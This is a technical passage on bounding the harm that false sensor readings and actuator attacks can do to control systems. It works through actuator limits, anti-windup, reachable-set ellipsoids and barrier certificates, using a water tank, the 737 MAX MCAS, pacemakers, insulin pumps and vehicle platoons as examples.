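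A held reading can hide a real change. If debris blocks the tank's outlet just as a 65 s hold begins, with the valve passing 5 L/s, the water rises 16 cm while the display still shows 1.0 m. With the valve fully open, it rises 39 cm, to just below the high-level switch. The switch therefore has to respond to the water itself, not to the held reading.

A hold that checks only one channel can reject a real but sudden change, just as the filter that discards large jumps can. Comparing the three channels first avoids this, because a real change appears in all of them.

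Data can also stop arriving. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2009), an interim report, describes a separate fault called "dozing", in which units of the same type stopped sending data for the rest of the flight. A computer that held the last value would have had a steady, believable reading that became less accurate over time, like the frozen gauge at Buncefield. On the A330, a warning computer checked whether fresh data was arriving and showed the crew a fault message if it wasn't. The tank needs the same check, with a display that marks a held reading as old and shows its age.

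## Limit how far, how fast and how often actuators can act

Voting, filters and timers are meant to keep false readings from reaching the controller, but they can't stop one that appears on every channel and outlasts the timer. Actuator limits still apply in that case because they restrict the command, whatever the reading. An authority limit caps how far the actuator can move, and a rate limit caps how fast. A designer can also add a cumulative limit, which caps how much the actuator can do in total over a period.

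### Authority limits

An authority limit works against an artefact of any length if the plant settles by itself. With the straight-line outflow, the 8 L/s cap holds the tank at 1.6 m only because more water flows out as the level rises. If a pump removed a constant 5 L/s instead, the cap would leave a surplus of 3 L/s, and the water would reach the rim after 533 s. Aircraft and cars behave more like the pumped tank, since a small steering error that lasts long enough still takes a car off the road.

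Two parallel inlet pipes can keep the tank from running dry as well as from overflowing, which a cap on inflow alone cannot do. Suppose one pipe has no valve and always delivers 4 L/s, while a small valve on the other adds between 0 and 2.5 L/s. The controller can choose any inflow from 4 to 6.5 L/s, and the water settles between 0.8 and 1.3 m. With the square-root outflow, the range is 0.64 to 1.69 m, which is still above the heater and below the rim. The high-level switch needs a shut-off valve upstream of both pipes, because closing the small valve alone would leave 4 L/s running.

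The narrow range also limits the controller when the readings are correct. Filling the tank from empty to 1.0 m takes nearly ten minutes, compared with 216 s through the original valve. If somebody draws an extra 3 L/s, the controller cannot make up the difference, and the level falls towards 0.7 m.

### Rate limits

A slow motor, a narrow passage in a hydraulic line or a few lines of separate firmware can limit an actuator's speed. If the motor on the tank's valve takes 120 s to move it from shut to fully open, the flow changes by at most 0.1 L/s every second.

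Suppose a false reading lasts 10 s and the valve starts at 5 L/s. It opens to 6 L/s, then takes another 10 s to return. The extra flow averages 0.5 L/s over 20 s, which adds 10 L of water, or 5 mm of level. In general, with a rate limit r and an artefact of d seconds,

extra water = r × d²

until the valve reaches its stop. The square means that a rate limit is very good at containing short artefacts but does little about long ones. The table gives the highest rise above 1.0 m for an artefact that calls for a fully open valve. The middle column assumes that the valve can move instantly in both directions.

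| Length of artefact | Rise with an instant valve | Rise with the rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 3.5 mm | 0.05 mm |
| 10 s | 35 mm | 5 mm |
| 60 s | 0.20 m | 0.16 m |
| 300 s | 0.74 m | 0.71 m |

The rate limit also slows the valve's closing, so most of the benefit is gone by 60 s. An artefact must last about 359 s to make the tank overflow with the rate limit, and about 339 s without it.

Repeated artefacts can defeat the limit sooner. If 10 s artefacts are separated by only 5 s of true readings, the valve opens by 1 L/s during each artefact but closes by only 0.5 L/s in each gap, so it is fully open after just over three minutes.

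Letting the valve close faster than it opens helps prevent an overflow, but it also lets false high readings lower the water level. Each one would shut the valve at once, and the inflow would then recover by only 0.1 L/s every second. If a one-second false high reading got past the filter every minute, the average inflow could not exceed about 2.9 L/s, whatever the controller commanded. The water would settle at 0.58 m, or 0.34 m with the square-root outflow, which is getting close to the heater.

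Rate limits also add lag to a control loop, by an amount that depends on the size of the swing. If a command swings by 5 L/s either side of its average once every 126 s, the valve cannot keep up. It moves back and forth at its top speed, reaches only 3.1 L/s either side, and lags the command by 51 degrees. That is more than the tank loop's phase margin of 39 degrees at its present settings, but the smaller swing offsets some of the extra lag. The designer therefore can't tell from the margin alone whether a large disturbance will leave the loop oscillating, and should simulate one.

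A rate limit must not slow down the emergency response. Suppose debris blocks the outlet while the valve is fully open, and the high-level switch sits 2 cm too high, at 1.42 m. The aged float and the persistence delay the switch's response by 20 s, during which the water rises to 1.54 m. If the switch can then close the valve in 70 s, the water stops at 1.75 m. If the closing command passes through the rate limiter, closing takes 120 s and the tank overflows. The switch therefore needs its own path to a valve that can close quickly. This means putting the rate limit in firmware, or fitting a separate shut-off valve if the control valve has a slow motor.

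### Cumulative limits

Neither an authority limit nor a rate limit keeps count of what the actuator has already done. A cumulative limit does, and the tank can have one made entirely of plumbing. The valve draws from a 600-litre supply tank, which refills through a pipe that passes at most 5.5 L/s. In any T seconds, the valve can then deliver no more than

600 + 5.5T litres

The controller can still use the full 12 L/s for short periods. If false readings hold the valve open, the supply tank empties in about a minute and a half, and the inflow drops to 5.5 L/s. In the worst case the water reaches 1.37 m, or 1.50 m with the square-root outflow. These maximums hold for any number of bursts with any gaps between them, including the pattern of 60 s bursts and 10 s gaps that would otherwise cause an overflow.

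Normal use draws 5 L/s, so the supply tank refills at only 0.5 L/s and takes 20 minutes to recover after it empties. Filling the main tank from empty takes over 13 minutes. Firmware that reads a flow meter could enforce the same limit without the second tank, but it would depend on the meter reading correctly. It would also need a rule for resetting the count, and a bad rule could make the limit useless.

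### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX limited each action of its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) but had no effective limit on their total. The aircraft's engines were larger and further forward than its predecessor's, which made the control column feel too light as the aircraft approached a stall. MCAS made the column feel heavier by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

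The original MCAS design read one angle-of-attack vane and acted only in manual flight with the flaps up, according to a review by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020). When the angle was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed and less at high speed. Moving it the full 2.5 degrees took about nine seconds. *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019) reports the Indonesian investigators' finding that Boeing raised the maximum movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees during development.

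Each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a set amount from its current position. If the pilots pressed the electric trim switches on the control wheel, the stabiliser followed their input. Releasing the switches reset MCAS, which issued another command five seconds later if the measured angle of attack was still too high.

This design assumed that pilots would trim the aircraft fully back to neutral after each command. If they did, the total movement could not exceed 2.5 degrees. If they reversed only part of each command, the remainders added up. For example, a stabiliser that starts 5 degrees from its nose-down stop reaches it during the fourth 2.5-degree command if the pilots take back 1.5 degrees after each one. Even a partial correction reset the system and allowed another command, whereas pilots who never touched the switches would have received only one.

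On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left vane that read about 21 degrees too high. A repair shop had miscalibrated it, and nobody had noticed. AirInsight, an aviation trade site, counts 26 MCAS activations. The captain countered them with the trim switches for more than five minutes, then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were mostly much shorter.

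On the cockpit's trim scale, zero is fully nose-down and one unit is one degree. The flight recorder shows that four automatic commands then moved the stabiliser nose-down by 2.0, 0.6, 2.1 and 1.0 units in 47 seconds, and the first officer's inputs reversed only about 0.6 units in total. The stabiliser went from 5.4 units to 0.3, although no single command exceeded the 2.5-degree cap. By then the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 lb (42 kg) of force, while certification tests allow at most 75 lb for a short two-handed pull. All 189 people on board died.

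The previous flight had the same fault, but its crew used two cut-out switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. Without power, the motor could not move the stabiliser at all, but this protection depended on the crew recognising the problem among several other warnings.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. According to Flightradar24, a flight-tracking service, the Ethiopian investigators concluded that the probable cause was repeated nose-down commands triggered by a false angle-of-attack reading. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, found that an object, most likely a bird, had torn off the angle-of-attack vane. The two false readings had different causes, but MCAS repeated its command in both cases.

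On other 737s, pulling the column back operates a switch that stops automatic trim from pushing the nose down. Boeing also let MCAS override this older safeguard, because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back.

Boeing's redesign kept the 2.5-degree limit on each command and added limits on repetition and on the total:

| Feature | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Vanes | One | Two; a lasting difference of more than 5.5 degrees switches MCAS off for the flight |
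| Largest single command | 2.5 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Condition for another command | The pilot releases the trim switch, and five seconds pass | The measured angle falls well below the threshold, then rises above it again |
| Limit on the total | The stabiliser's end stop | MCAS switches off at a set distance from the stabiliser's starting position |

In the redesign, a pilot who trims the aircraft only pauses an MCAS command, and MCAS can complete it when the pilot stops trimming. After the angle of attack falls, MCAS reverses its own stabilizer movement. The limit on total movement covers cases in which repeated commands still add up, and it leaves the pilots enough elevator movement to hold the aircraft level with the column alone. The FAA doesn't expect this limit ever to be reached, because the other changes should prevent repeated commands.

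The limits matter because MCAS can still depend on one vane. If the electronics detect a broken circuit in one vane, MCAS continues with the other. If that vane then sticks at a high angle, MCAS issues one command of at most 2.5 degrees. The limit on total movement is measured from a starting position, which the computers reset after one minute on autopilot or five minutes of manual flight with the angle below the threshold. The limit therefore caps the movement between resets, and over a whole flight it relies on the crew using those minutes to correct the trim.

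### Pacemakers and the gap between pulses

A pacemaker can run away, sending pulses much too often, if its normal timing fails. *Differentiation of Sinoatrial-like Cardiomyocytes as a Biological Pacemaker Model* gives depleted batteries and software errors as causes. The rate can reach 200 beats a minute and may lead to ventricular fibrillation, though such failures are rare in modern devices.

The hardware protection in a pacemaker is a separate timer that starts with each pulse and blocks the next one until a minimum time has passed. For example, a minimum gap of a third of a second limits the rate to 180 beats a minute, whatever the software commands. The timer needs its own clock, because a shared clock that ran too fast would also shorten the gap. The timer does not protect against the opposite failure, in which interference makes the pacemaker withhold a pulse that the heart needs.

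Limiting the interval between pulses is enough here because the danger comes from the pulse rate. A heart that beats at a safe rate recovers between pulses, so the number of earlier pulses doesn't matter much. The stabiliser, by contrast, stayed where each command left it, so repeated commands could add up.

Pacemakers also have a lower, programmable limit on how fast they pace, and setting it too low can make the heart rate drop during exercise. A dual-chamber pacemaker senses each beat of the upper chambers and paces the lower ones to match. If the upper chambers beat faster than the limit, the pacemaker skips some beats. In the worst case it follows only every second beat, so when the upper chambers reach 140 beats a minute, the lower ones drop to 70. *Cardiopulmonary Exercise Testing in Patients with Cardiac Pacemakers* points out that this happens just as the patient is working harder.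 Clinics often leave the limit at the value set at implantation, which may suit an inactive patient but not one who starts an exercise programme.

### Insulin that is still active

An artificial pancreas (an automatic insulin pump with a glucose sensor) needs a limit on the total insulin it delivers over time, because each dose keeps working for hours. If the controller reacts to another high reading before the last dose has taken effect, the doses can add up. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* (Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues, 2016) lists giving too much or too little insulin among the device's main hazards.

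The usual limit applies to insulin on board, the estimated amount still active in the body. The pump calculates this estimate from its own record of past doses, so a false glucose reading does not corrupt the estimate. To enforce the limit, *An Improved PID Algorithm Based on Insulin-on-Board Estimate for Blood Glucose Control* multiplies the controller's output by a factor between 0 and 1. *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* puts a fixed layer around a system in which a learned controller sets meal doses. When active insulin approaches the limit, the layer changes the glucose target so that the pump stops.

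Subtracting active insulin from the next dose is a weaker rule. *AIDCare*, a proof of concept for a calculator that clinicians supervise, combines it with a maximum for each dose. Leaving out the part for meals, its formula is

dose = the smaller of the maximum dose and (glucose − target) / sensitivity − active insulin

with a minimum of zero. Sensitivity is the fall in glucose that one unit of insulin causes.

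Suppose a patient's glucose is on target at 110 mg/dL, but the sensor is stuck at 310. One unit lowers this patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, half of the active insulin wears off each hour, and the maximum dose is 3 units. The false reading calls for 200/50 = 4 units. If an automatic system applied each rule once an hour, the first three doses would be:

| Rule | Doses, in units | Total | Active after the third dose |
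|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of 3 units per dose | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 5.25 |
| The same maximum, minus active insulin | 3, 2.5, 2 | 7.5 | 4 |
| No more than 0.8 units active | 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Subtracting active insulin barely helps, because dosing stops only when the active insulin equals the dose calculated from the false reading. The fixed cap is instead based on the dose that would cause harm. If each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, it takes 40/50 = 0.8 units to lower it from 110 to 70 mg/dL, below which glucose is too low.

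The cap still doesn't make a false reading safe if it lasts indefinitely. As the active insulin wears off, the pump can replace it, so glucose keeps falling by about 20 mg/dL an hour. If food and the body's own defences don't raise it, glucose reaches 70 mg/dL after two hours, compared with 27 minutes under the other two rules. That gives the patient about an hour and a half more for a finger-prick test or a second sensor to reveal the fault.

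A cap of 0.8 units would be far too low for meals. If one unit covers 10 g of carbohydrate, a meal with 60 g needs 6 units. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints for a Hybrid Artificial Pancreas* (Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses one strategy to set the limit during fasting and another after meals. A higher limit after meals lets a false reading do more harm, so the system is least protected when it has just allowed for a large meal. A cap on insulin also can't protect against a falsely low reading, which makes the pump give too little.

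### When the controller does not know about the limit

Limits can also make a controller behave badly after the false reading has ended. While the tank's valve is fully open, the controller's running total of the shortfall keeps growing, a problem called integrator wind-up. When the true readings return, the controller must reduce this total before it closes the valve.

The tank's present settings are K = 100 and L = 1. If the level signal is lost for 60 s, the controller receives a reading of zero and adds a one-metre shortfall to its stored total every second. By the end of the loss, this total adds 60 L/s to the controller's command. Without the total, the water would stop at 1.20 m. With it, the valve stays fully open for another minute after the signal returns, and the water peaks at 1.37 m, even ignoring the delays in the filter and the valve. The stored total also means that, without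 the high-level switch, losing the signal for just over three minutes would make the tank overflow. The earlier figure of 339 s assumed that the valve closed promptly.

The standard remedy, anti-windup, has two common forms:

- The controller stops adding to its total while the actuator is at a limit and the error would push it further in the same direction.
- The controller subtracts a share of the difference between the flow it asked for and the flow the valve can deliver, so the total falls back towards a useful value.

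With the first form, the lost signal drives the valve to its stop immediately and the total stays at zero. When the true reading of 1.20 m returns, the command is 5 − 100 × 0.20 = −15 L/s, so the valve shuts as fast as it can and the peak stays close to 1.20 m.

Both forms must use the actual limit. If separate firmware caps the flow at 8 L/s but the controller's program uses 12, the controller keeps adding to its total whenever it commands a flow between the two. A rate limit causes the same problem while the valve lags behind the command. The limiter should therefore send the controller the flow it has allowed, over a one-way connection that a faulty controller cannot use to change the limit.

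## Calculate the worst state the plant can reach

A false reading can harm the tank only through the command to the valve, so a designer can ignore the readings and the controller and calculate which levels the tank could reach under any sequence of commands within the valve's limits. These levels form the reachable set. If the set contains no dangerous level, no false reading can cause one, because the calculation covers every command that a false reading could produce.

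For example, if the valve passes at most 8.5 L/s, the level never rises above 1.7 m, whether the commands come from an engineer's formula or a neural network.

The argument must cover every way a reading can affect the plant. If a false low reading also leads an operator to open a bypass pipe, the reachable set must allow for the bypass. It must also allow for other inflows. The 10 cm between 1.7 m and the rim leaves room for an unexpected inflow of 0.5 L/s, such as from a leaking valve on another pipe. With the square-root outflow, the cap has to be 6.5 L/s instead, which holds the water at 1.69 m.

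### The tank's bounds in one table

The cap gives the worst case for any artefact. The other safeguards give tighter limits for artefacts that are shorter or affect fewer channels. The table combines these limits for the tank with all its safeguards: three level channels and a mid-value selector, the median and low-pass filters, the halved controller settings with anti-windup, the 8.5 L/s cap, and the aged high-level switch, which has a 10 s delay and trips at 1.42 m at worst.

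| False readings | What sets the bound | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, any values, for ever | Mid-value selection | 1.04 m |
| All channels, any values, for less than 2 s in any 4 s | Median over time | 1.00 m |
| All channels, any values, in 60 s bursts at least 60 s apart | Flow cap, then the controller's recovery | 1.19 m |
| All channels 0.3 m too low, for ever | Controller | 1.30 m |
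| All channels, any values, for ever | High-level switch | 1.44 m |
| The same, with the switch broken | Flow cap | 1.70 m |
| The same, with the switch working and the outlet blocked | High-level switch | 1.65 m |
| The same, with the switch broken and the outlet blocked | Nothing | Overflow after 188 s |

The value in the first row is higher than the 2 cm error of a healthy channel because a faulty channel can swing the middle value back and forth between the two good readings. A steady error of 2 cm moves the water by 2 cm, but if the swing is in time with the control loop, the loop amplifies it and the water moves almost twice as far.

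For the 60 s bursts, the filters and the controller may take up to 20 s to shut the valve after true readings return, so in each two-minute cycle the valve is open for at most 80 s and shut for at least 40 s. The peaks rise from one burst to the next and level off at 1.19 m.

With square-root outflow and the 6.5 L/s cap, the three rows that end at 1.44, 1.70 and 1.65 m end at 1.43, 1.69 and 1.60 m instead.

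None of these figures protects the heater, which still depends on the low-level switch, because the reachable set extends down to an empty tank.

### Why damping matters

The tank has a highest reachable level because it drains faster as it fills. Engineers call a plant damped if it returns towards its resting point by itself in this way. Write x for the distance from the resting point and u for the effect of the command, which the actuator keeps between −u_max and +u_max. The simplest model of a plant is

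x' = ax + u

where x' is the rate at which x changes. The sign of a determines what an actuator limit can achieve.

If a is negative, the plant is damped, and x cannot go beyond u_max divided by the size of a, however long the worst command lasts. For the tank, this limit is 0.7 m, the distance between 1.0 and 1.7 m. Halving the permitted change in flow halves that distance.

If a is zero, as in the tank with a pumped outflow, x keeps growing for as long as the false command lasts. A car is worse still, because the command sets its acceleration and both its speed and its position build up. With a steady acceleration error of a m/s² (here a is the acceleration, as is usual in this formula), the distance grows as

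½at²

Suppose false readings make a car accelerate at 2 m/s² towards a car 25 m ahead that was moving at the same speed. It closes the gap in 5 s. Halving the acceleration limit extends this to only 7 s, and doubling the time to 10 s requires a limit of 0.5 m/s². A lower limit gives something else more time to intervene, but it doesn't bound the state the car can eventually reach. Air resistance damps a real car's speed, but far too weakly to prevent the collision.

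If a is positive, the plant is unstable and moves away from its resting point by itself, like a self-balancing robot that has begun to lean. Once x exceeds u_max/a, ax is larger than the actuator's largest correction, and the robot falls even if every later reading is correct. With a = 2 per second and corrections of up to 10 degrees per second, the robot cannot recover from a lean of more than 5 degrees.

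A false reading that demands the full command in the wrong direction takes an upright robot to that point in

ln 2 / a = 0.35 s

The actuator limit does not appear in this formula because halving it would halve both the speed of the false push and the lean from which the robot can recover, leaving the time unchanged. It would also make the robot less able to recover from a real push. For an unstable plant, the false reading has to end or be rejected before the point of no return.

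### Enclosing the reachable set in an ellipsoid

The reachable set is a range of levels when there is only one level and one valve. With several tanks or vehicles, it becomes a complicated shape in many dimensions, so Giraldo and colleagues enclose it in an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) and check that the ellipsoid contains no dangerous states.

They describe the plant in short time steps:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

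Here x lists the plant's distances from its resting point, u lists the commands, and A and B hold fixed numbers. The ellipsoid consists of all states for which V = xᵀPx is no more than 1, where the table of numbers P sets its size and shape. The method looks for a P, and a number α between 0 and 1, such that for every state and every permitted command

V(next) ≤ αV(now) + (1 − α) × the average of (command/limit)² over all actuators

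No command exceeds its limit, so the average is at most 1. If V is at most 1 now, it is at most α + (1 − α) = 1 at the next step and at every step after that. Because the plant starts inside the ellipsoid, it can never leave it.

The tank shows the same reasoning in one dimension. Let x be the level minus 1.0 m and let the inflow vary by up to 3.5 L/s either side of 5 L/s. Over one second,

x(next) = 0.9975x + 0.0025 × 0.7 × (u/3.5)

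The new x is a weighted average of the old x and a number between −0.7 and 0.7, so x can't leave that range. The "ellipsoid" is the range from 0.3 to 1.7 m, and in this case it is exact.

In more dimensions, the ellipsoid is usually larger than the set of states the plant can reach. One reason is that the method also replaces the limits on the commands with an ellipsoid. For two actuators limited to ±1, this allows an impossible command of 1.4 for one when the other is at zero. The plant may therefore be safe even if the ellipsoid of states includes a dangerous one.

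In the second stage, a computer searches for a new P and a new set of limits together, making the limits as large as it can while keeping the ellipsoid out of the dangerous states. The designer runs this search once, before building the plant, so it adds no work to the control loop.

Hadizadeh Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017) presented an earlier version of the method in *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*. To test how closely the ellipsoid fits the states the plant can reach, they simulated 10,000 command sequences of 1,000 steps each on a small example with two state variables. The states reached came close to filling the ellipse. Two variables are an easy case, so the result may not carry over to larger plants.

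### Four tanks and four vehicles

Giraldo and colleagues tested their method in two simulations. In the first, two pumps supply four tanks, each 20 cm high. Each pump feeds one lower tank directly and the other through an upper tank, so each pump affects the level in both lower tanks. The pumps run on 0 to 12 V, and settings of 8.6 and 3.2 V keep the level in both lower tanks at 12 cm.

With the full range of voltages available, adding a constant false value to the pump commands overflowed one tank. An attack found by optimisation overflowed both lower tanks while changing the commands as little as possible. Sending random commands or multiplying a sensor reading by a growing factor did little harm, so testing only those two attacks would have made the plant look safe.

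The method then reduced the pump ranges to ±1.48 V and ±1.65 V around their normal settings, about a quarter of the original range. None of the attacks overflowed a tank, and a search over as many as 5,000 time steps found no other attack that could.

The paper's parameters are enough to check these limits. More water from either pump can only raise the levels, so the worst command is to run both pumps at their upper limits. In the straight-line model that the method uses, the level in the fullest tank then settles at just under 19 cm. In a tank that drains by gravity, it settles at 19.9 cm. The tank doesn't overflow, but the margin is less than a millimetre, and an outlet 1% narrower than assumed would make it overflow. Giraldo and colleagues acknowledge that a straight-line model is typically valid only near its operating point, so a designer should repeat the final check with the plant's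 real behaviour.

In the second simulation, four vehicles drive 2 m apart at 30 m/s. On-board controllers keep the gaps, and the vehicles also exchange acceleration commands by radio. The attacker controls the radioed commands to the first and last vehicles and tries to make the middle two collide.

| Limit on the radioed acceleration | Result |
|---|---|
| ±4 m/s² | The front vehicle brakes and the rear one accelerates; a crash follows within 2 s |
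| ±2.3 m/s² | The same attack fails, but an oscillating one causes a crash after 8 s |
| ±1.58 m/s² | The ellipsoid stays clear of every collision, so no attack on these commands can succeed |

In the oscillating attack, the rear vehicle accelerates, brakes and accelerates again, sending a shock wave through the line. An engineer who tested a limit of 2.3 m/s² against only the obvious attack would have approved it, though it was unsafe. The simulation does not show whether a limit between 1.58 and 2.3 m/s² would have been enough.

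The paper uses the symbol γ for the square of the limit in its method but for the limit itself in its description of the vehicles, so anyone reusing these figures should check which is meant. The table gives the limits that the simulation applied. If the calculated value of 1.58 is a square, the proven limit is 1.26 m/s².

The guarantee for the vehicles is also narrower than the one for the tanks, because the proof covers false radio messages but not false distance readings. In this simulation, only the on-board controllers damp the vehicles' motion and pull them back to their 2 m spacing, and they need true measurements of distance and speed to do so. If false distance readings made the controllers work against the driver, two neighbouring vehicles could close the gap in 1.1 s even with every command limited to 1.58 m/s².

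### Does a safe limit always exist?

Giraldo and colleagues state that their design problem is "always feasible" if the plant starts in a safe state. They reason that a designer could reduce every limit to zero, and a plant with no actuator input would stay safe.

If the tank's valve is stuck at 5 L/s, the level returns to 1.0 m from wherever it starts. But a balancing robot with no input falls over, and with no input, a car already going faster than the one ahead runs into it. The plant therefore has to start in a safe state and stay safe without corrections.

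The method's inequality contains this condition. With every command at zero, the inequality becomes V(next) ≤ αV(now), and since α is below 1, the plant must move back towards its resting point by itself. No ellipsoid can satisfy the inequality for an undamped or unstable plant, however small the limits are. Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues noted in the earlier paper that the reachable set of an unstable plant has no bound.

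A safe limit also has to leave the actuator enough range to do its job. The earlier paper gives the example of three vehicles travelling in a line, 1 m apart, at 60 km/h. To prevent collisions, the method cut the limits on the extra acceleration from about 1 m/s² to 0.17 m/s² for two vehicles and 0.22 m/s² for the third. At 0.17 m/s², the extra acceleration alone takes 16 s to change a vehicle's speed by 10 km/h, compared with less than 3 s at the original limit. Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues report that the vehicles took longer to reach the desired speed.

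### The cost of a slow response

Giraldo and colleagues acknowledge that tighter limits can make a control system sluggish, and that some systems cannot tolerate this. They write that it was not a problem in their two examples. But they mainly report whether attacks succeed, and do not report how long the restricted pumps take to correct an ordinary disturbance.

With the valve capped, filling the example tank from empty to 1.0 m takes 355 s instead of 216 s. If somebody draws an extra 3 L/s, the valve can still hold the level at 1.0 m, but with only 0.5 L/s of spare flow. These drawbacks are modest, and in return the cap provides an overflow bound that needs no alarm, software or working sensor.

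Where permanently tight limits have greater drawbacks, Giraldo and colleagues suggest tightening them only after an attack alarm, or only as the plant approaches danger. Both ideas bring back the weakness that a fixed limit avoids, because an alarm can miss an attack and a false reading can make a nearly full tank look half empty. Giraldo and colleagues also note that software limits of this kind could themselves be attacked. *Control Barrier Function-Based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* develops the second idea for attacks on actuators, adapting the recovery to how close the plant is to danger. To work against false readings, such a scheme would first need a trustworthy estimate of that distance.

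Another option is to place a filter between the controller and the actuators that limits lasting commands more tightly than brief ones. Escudero, Murguia and colleagues (2021) take this approach in *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering*, arguing that a fixed limit can be too restrictive. They design the filter to change normal commands as little as possible while ensuring that the plant settles within its safe states whatever the commands.

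On the tank, such a filter could pass a sudden change in the command in full, then let half of it fade with a time constant of 100 s. The valve keeps its full 12 L/s range. If a false reading keeps the command at full flow indefinitely, the inflow starts at 12 L/s and falls to 8.5 L/s, and the water still stops at 1.7 m. Compared with the fixed cap, the filter lets through up to 350 extra litres after a sudden demand, which would help with a real disturbance. Like any limit in firmware, it has to run somewhere the attacker can't reach. Escudero and colleagues also assume a plant that settles by itself when the command is zero, so their filter doesn't help in the undamped and unstable cases.

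### A proof for a water-treatment plant

Real plants often combine smooth changes, such as a rising water level, with sudden ones, such as a pump switching on, and a single straight-line model describes this combination badly. Castellanos, Maghenem and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Safety in Cyber-Physical Systems*, dealt with both kinds of change in the Secure Water Treatment testbed. *Finding Causally Different Tests for an Industrial Control System* (2023) describes the testbed as a scaled-down purification plant that produces up to five gallons (about 19 litres) of drinking water a minute.

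Their proofs use a barrier certificate, a function that is zero or negative in the states where the plant starts and positive in the dangerous ones. If the function cannot rise above zero, the plant can never become dangerous. For the capped tank, a suitable function is

level − 1.7 m

When the function equals zero, its rate of change is (inflow − 8.5)/2000 metres per second, which is never positive because the inflow never exceeds 8.5 L/s. The proof holds for unlimited time and needs no simulation. In a larger plant, an expert has to find a function that works, and failing to find one doesn't show whether the plant is safe.

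Castellanos and colleagues modelled three of the plant's tanks, with the valves and pumps between them. They reached four results:

1. Without an attack, the levels stay within a safe range. The range has to be slightly wider than the controllers' normal one, because the motorised valves take time to open and close.
2. In the original design, an attacker who controls one actuator can cause harm. For example, holding the first pump off makes the second tank run too low, because the third stage keeps drawing water.
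3. After changes to the controllers' logic and to the plant's physical parameters, no commands to a single actuator can cause harm.
4. With two or more actuators under attack, the plant is unsafe whatever the logic.

The third result allows the designer to keep more of the actuators' range, because the remaining actuators can compensate for the false commands if their controllers receive true readings. In the original logic, the level in the second tank controls both the valve that fills that tank and the pump that supplies it. One false reading of that level could therefore cause wrong commands to two actuators, and the proof covers only one. A designer who wants to use this kind of result against false readings should count the actuators each sensor influences.

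The paper also shows how one actuator can limit the effect of another in a plant with no damping of its own. In its example, a small robot has to stay within radio range while an attacker controls its steering. The redesigned speed control drives the robot forwards or backwards only in the direction that brings it closer to the centre, so its distance from the centre never increases, however the attacker steers. This again depends on the speed control having the robot's true position.

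### Bounds that rely on an alarm

Other researchers obtain a bound by assuming the attacker wants to avoid detection. A program predicts each reading from the previous state and the commands, and an alarm sounds when the reading differs too much from the prediction. The attacker therefore has to keep the false readings close to the predictions.

Small differences can still add up. Suppose the tank's program predicts the level every second and corrects its estimate by a tenth of the difference between reading and prediction. The alarm sounds if the difference exceeds 1 cm. An attacker who always reports 1 cm less than the prediction lowers the estimate by 1 mm every second. The tank's damping limits the total error to

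0.001 / 0.0025 = 0.4 m

where 0.0025 is the share of any deviation that the tank loses each second. The controller holds its estimate at 1.0 m while the real level approaches 1.4 m, and the alarm stays silent. In an undamped plant the error would have no limit.

Correcting by a fiftieth of the difference instead of a tenth would reduce the error to 8 cm, but the estimate would respond more slowly to real disturbances. In *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) make this kind of adjustment systematically by choosing the corrections that give the smallest ellipsoid of possible errors. They assume an attacker who knows the whole system, controls every sensor and keeps the alarm rate exactly the same as usual. Noise normally causes a few false alarms, so their sudden absence could reveal the attack.

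They calculate their ellipsoids for a chosen probability and leave out rarer values, so the ellipsoids are not strict bounds like those used for the tank. They model noise with a bell curve, which allows arbitrarily large errors, so a set that covered every possibility would generally be unlimited.

An attacker who controls both the commands and the readings can avoid even this restriction. *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Griffioen, Krogh and Sinopoli, 2022) describes an attacker who subtracts the effect of the false commands from the readings. The readings then match those of normal operation, so no standard alarm of this type can detect the attack. In the tank example, the attacker could open the valve fully while the display stayed at 1.0 m.

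Griffioen and colleagues instead calculate a cautious estimate of how long the plant can be under such an attack and still be safe with a chosen probability. The operator then has to interrupt any attack within that time, for example by regularly reloading the control software from a trusted copy. For the tank with its original 12 L/s valve and no high-level switch, the reload would have to finish and the valve close within 339 s of the start of an attack. With the 8.5 L/s valve, there is no deadline for preventing an overflow.

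Alarm-based bounds also don't cover an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed. Escudero and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a hidden attack does smaller but lasting damage, while an open one can do more damage quickly but gives operators a chance to respond. An alarm threshold limits only hidden attacks, but an actuator limit applies to both.

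## Fit the safeguards around a learned controller

The highest water levels under the flow cap and the high-level switch hold for any controller, because their calculation doesn't depend on the controller. The first four bounds in the table, from 1.00 to 1.30 m, depend on the written control law. If a trained network replaces that law, those four bounds can't be relied on until somebody shows how the network responds. Until then, the designer should plan for 1.44 m, where the high-level switch stops the water, or 1.70 m if the switch is broken.

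### How sharply a controller reacts

With the tank's current settings, a reading 1 cm too low makes the written controller open the valve by 1 L/s at once, and by a further 0.6 L/s for every minute the error lasts. An engineer can get both figures from the formula, whereas a network may react strongly to an error that looks trivial.

The usual measure of this is the Lipschitz constant, L (unrelated to the setting L in the tank's formula). It is the smallest number for which

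|change in command| ≤ L × |change in reading|

for every pair of readings. For the written controller's immediate reaction, L is 100 L/s per metre. Compare a very small network, where s is the shortfall in metres:

command = 5 + 1000 × max(0, s − 0.030) − 1000 × max(0, s − 0.036)

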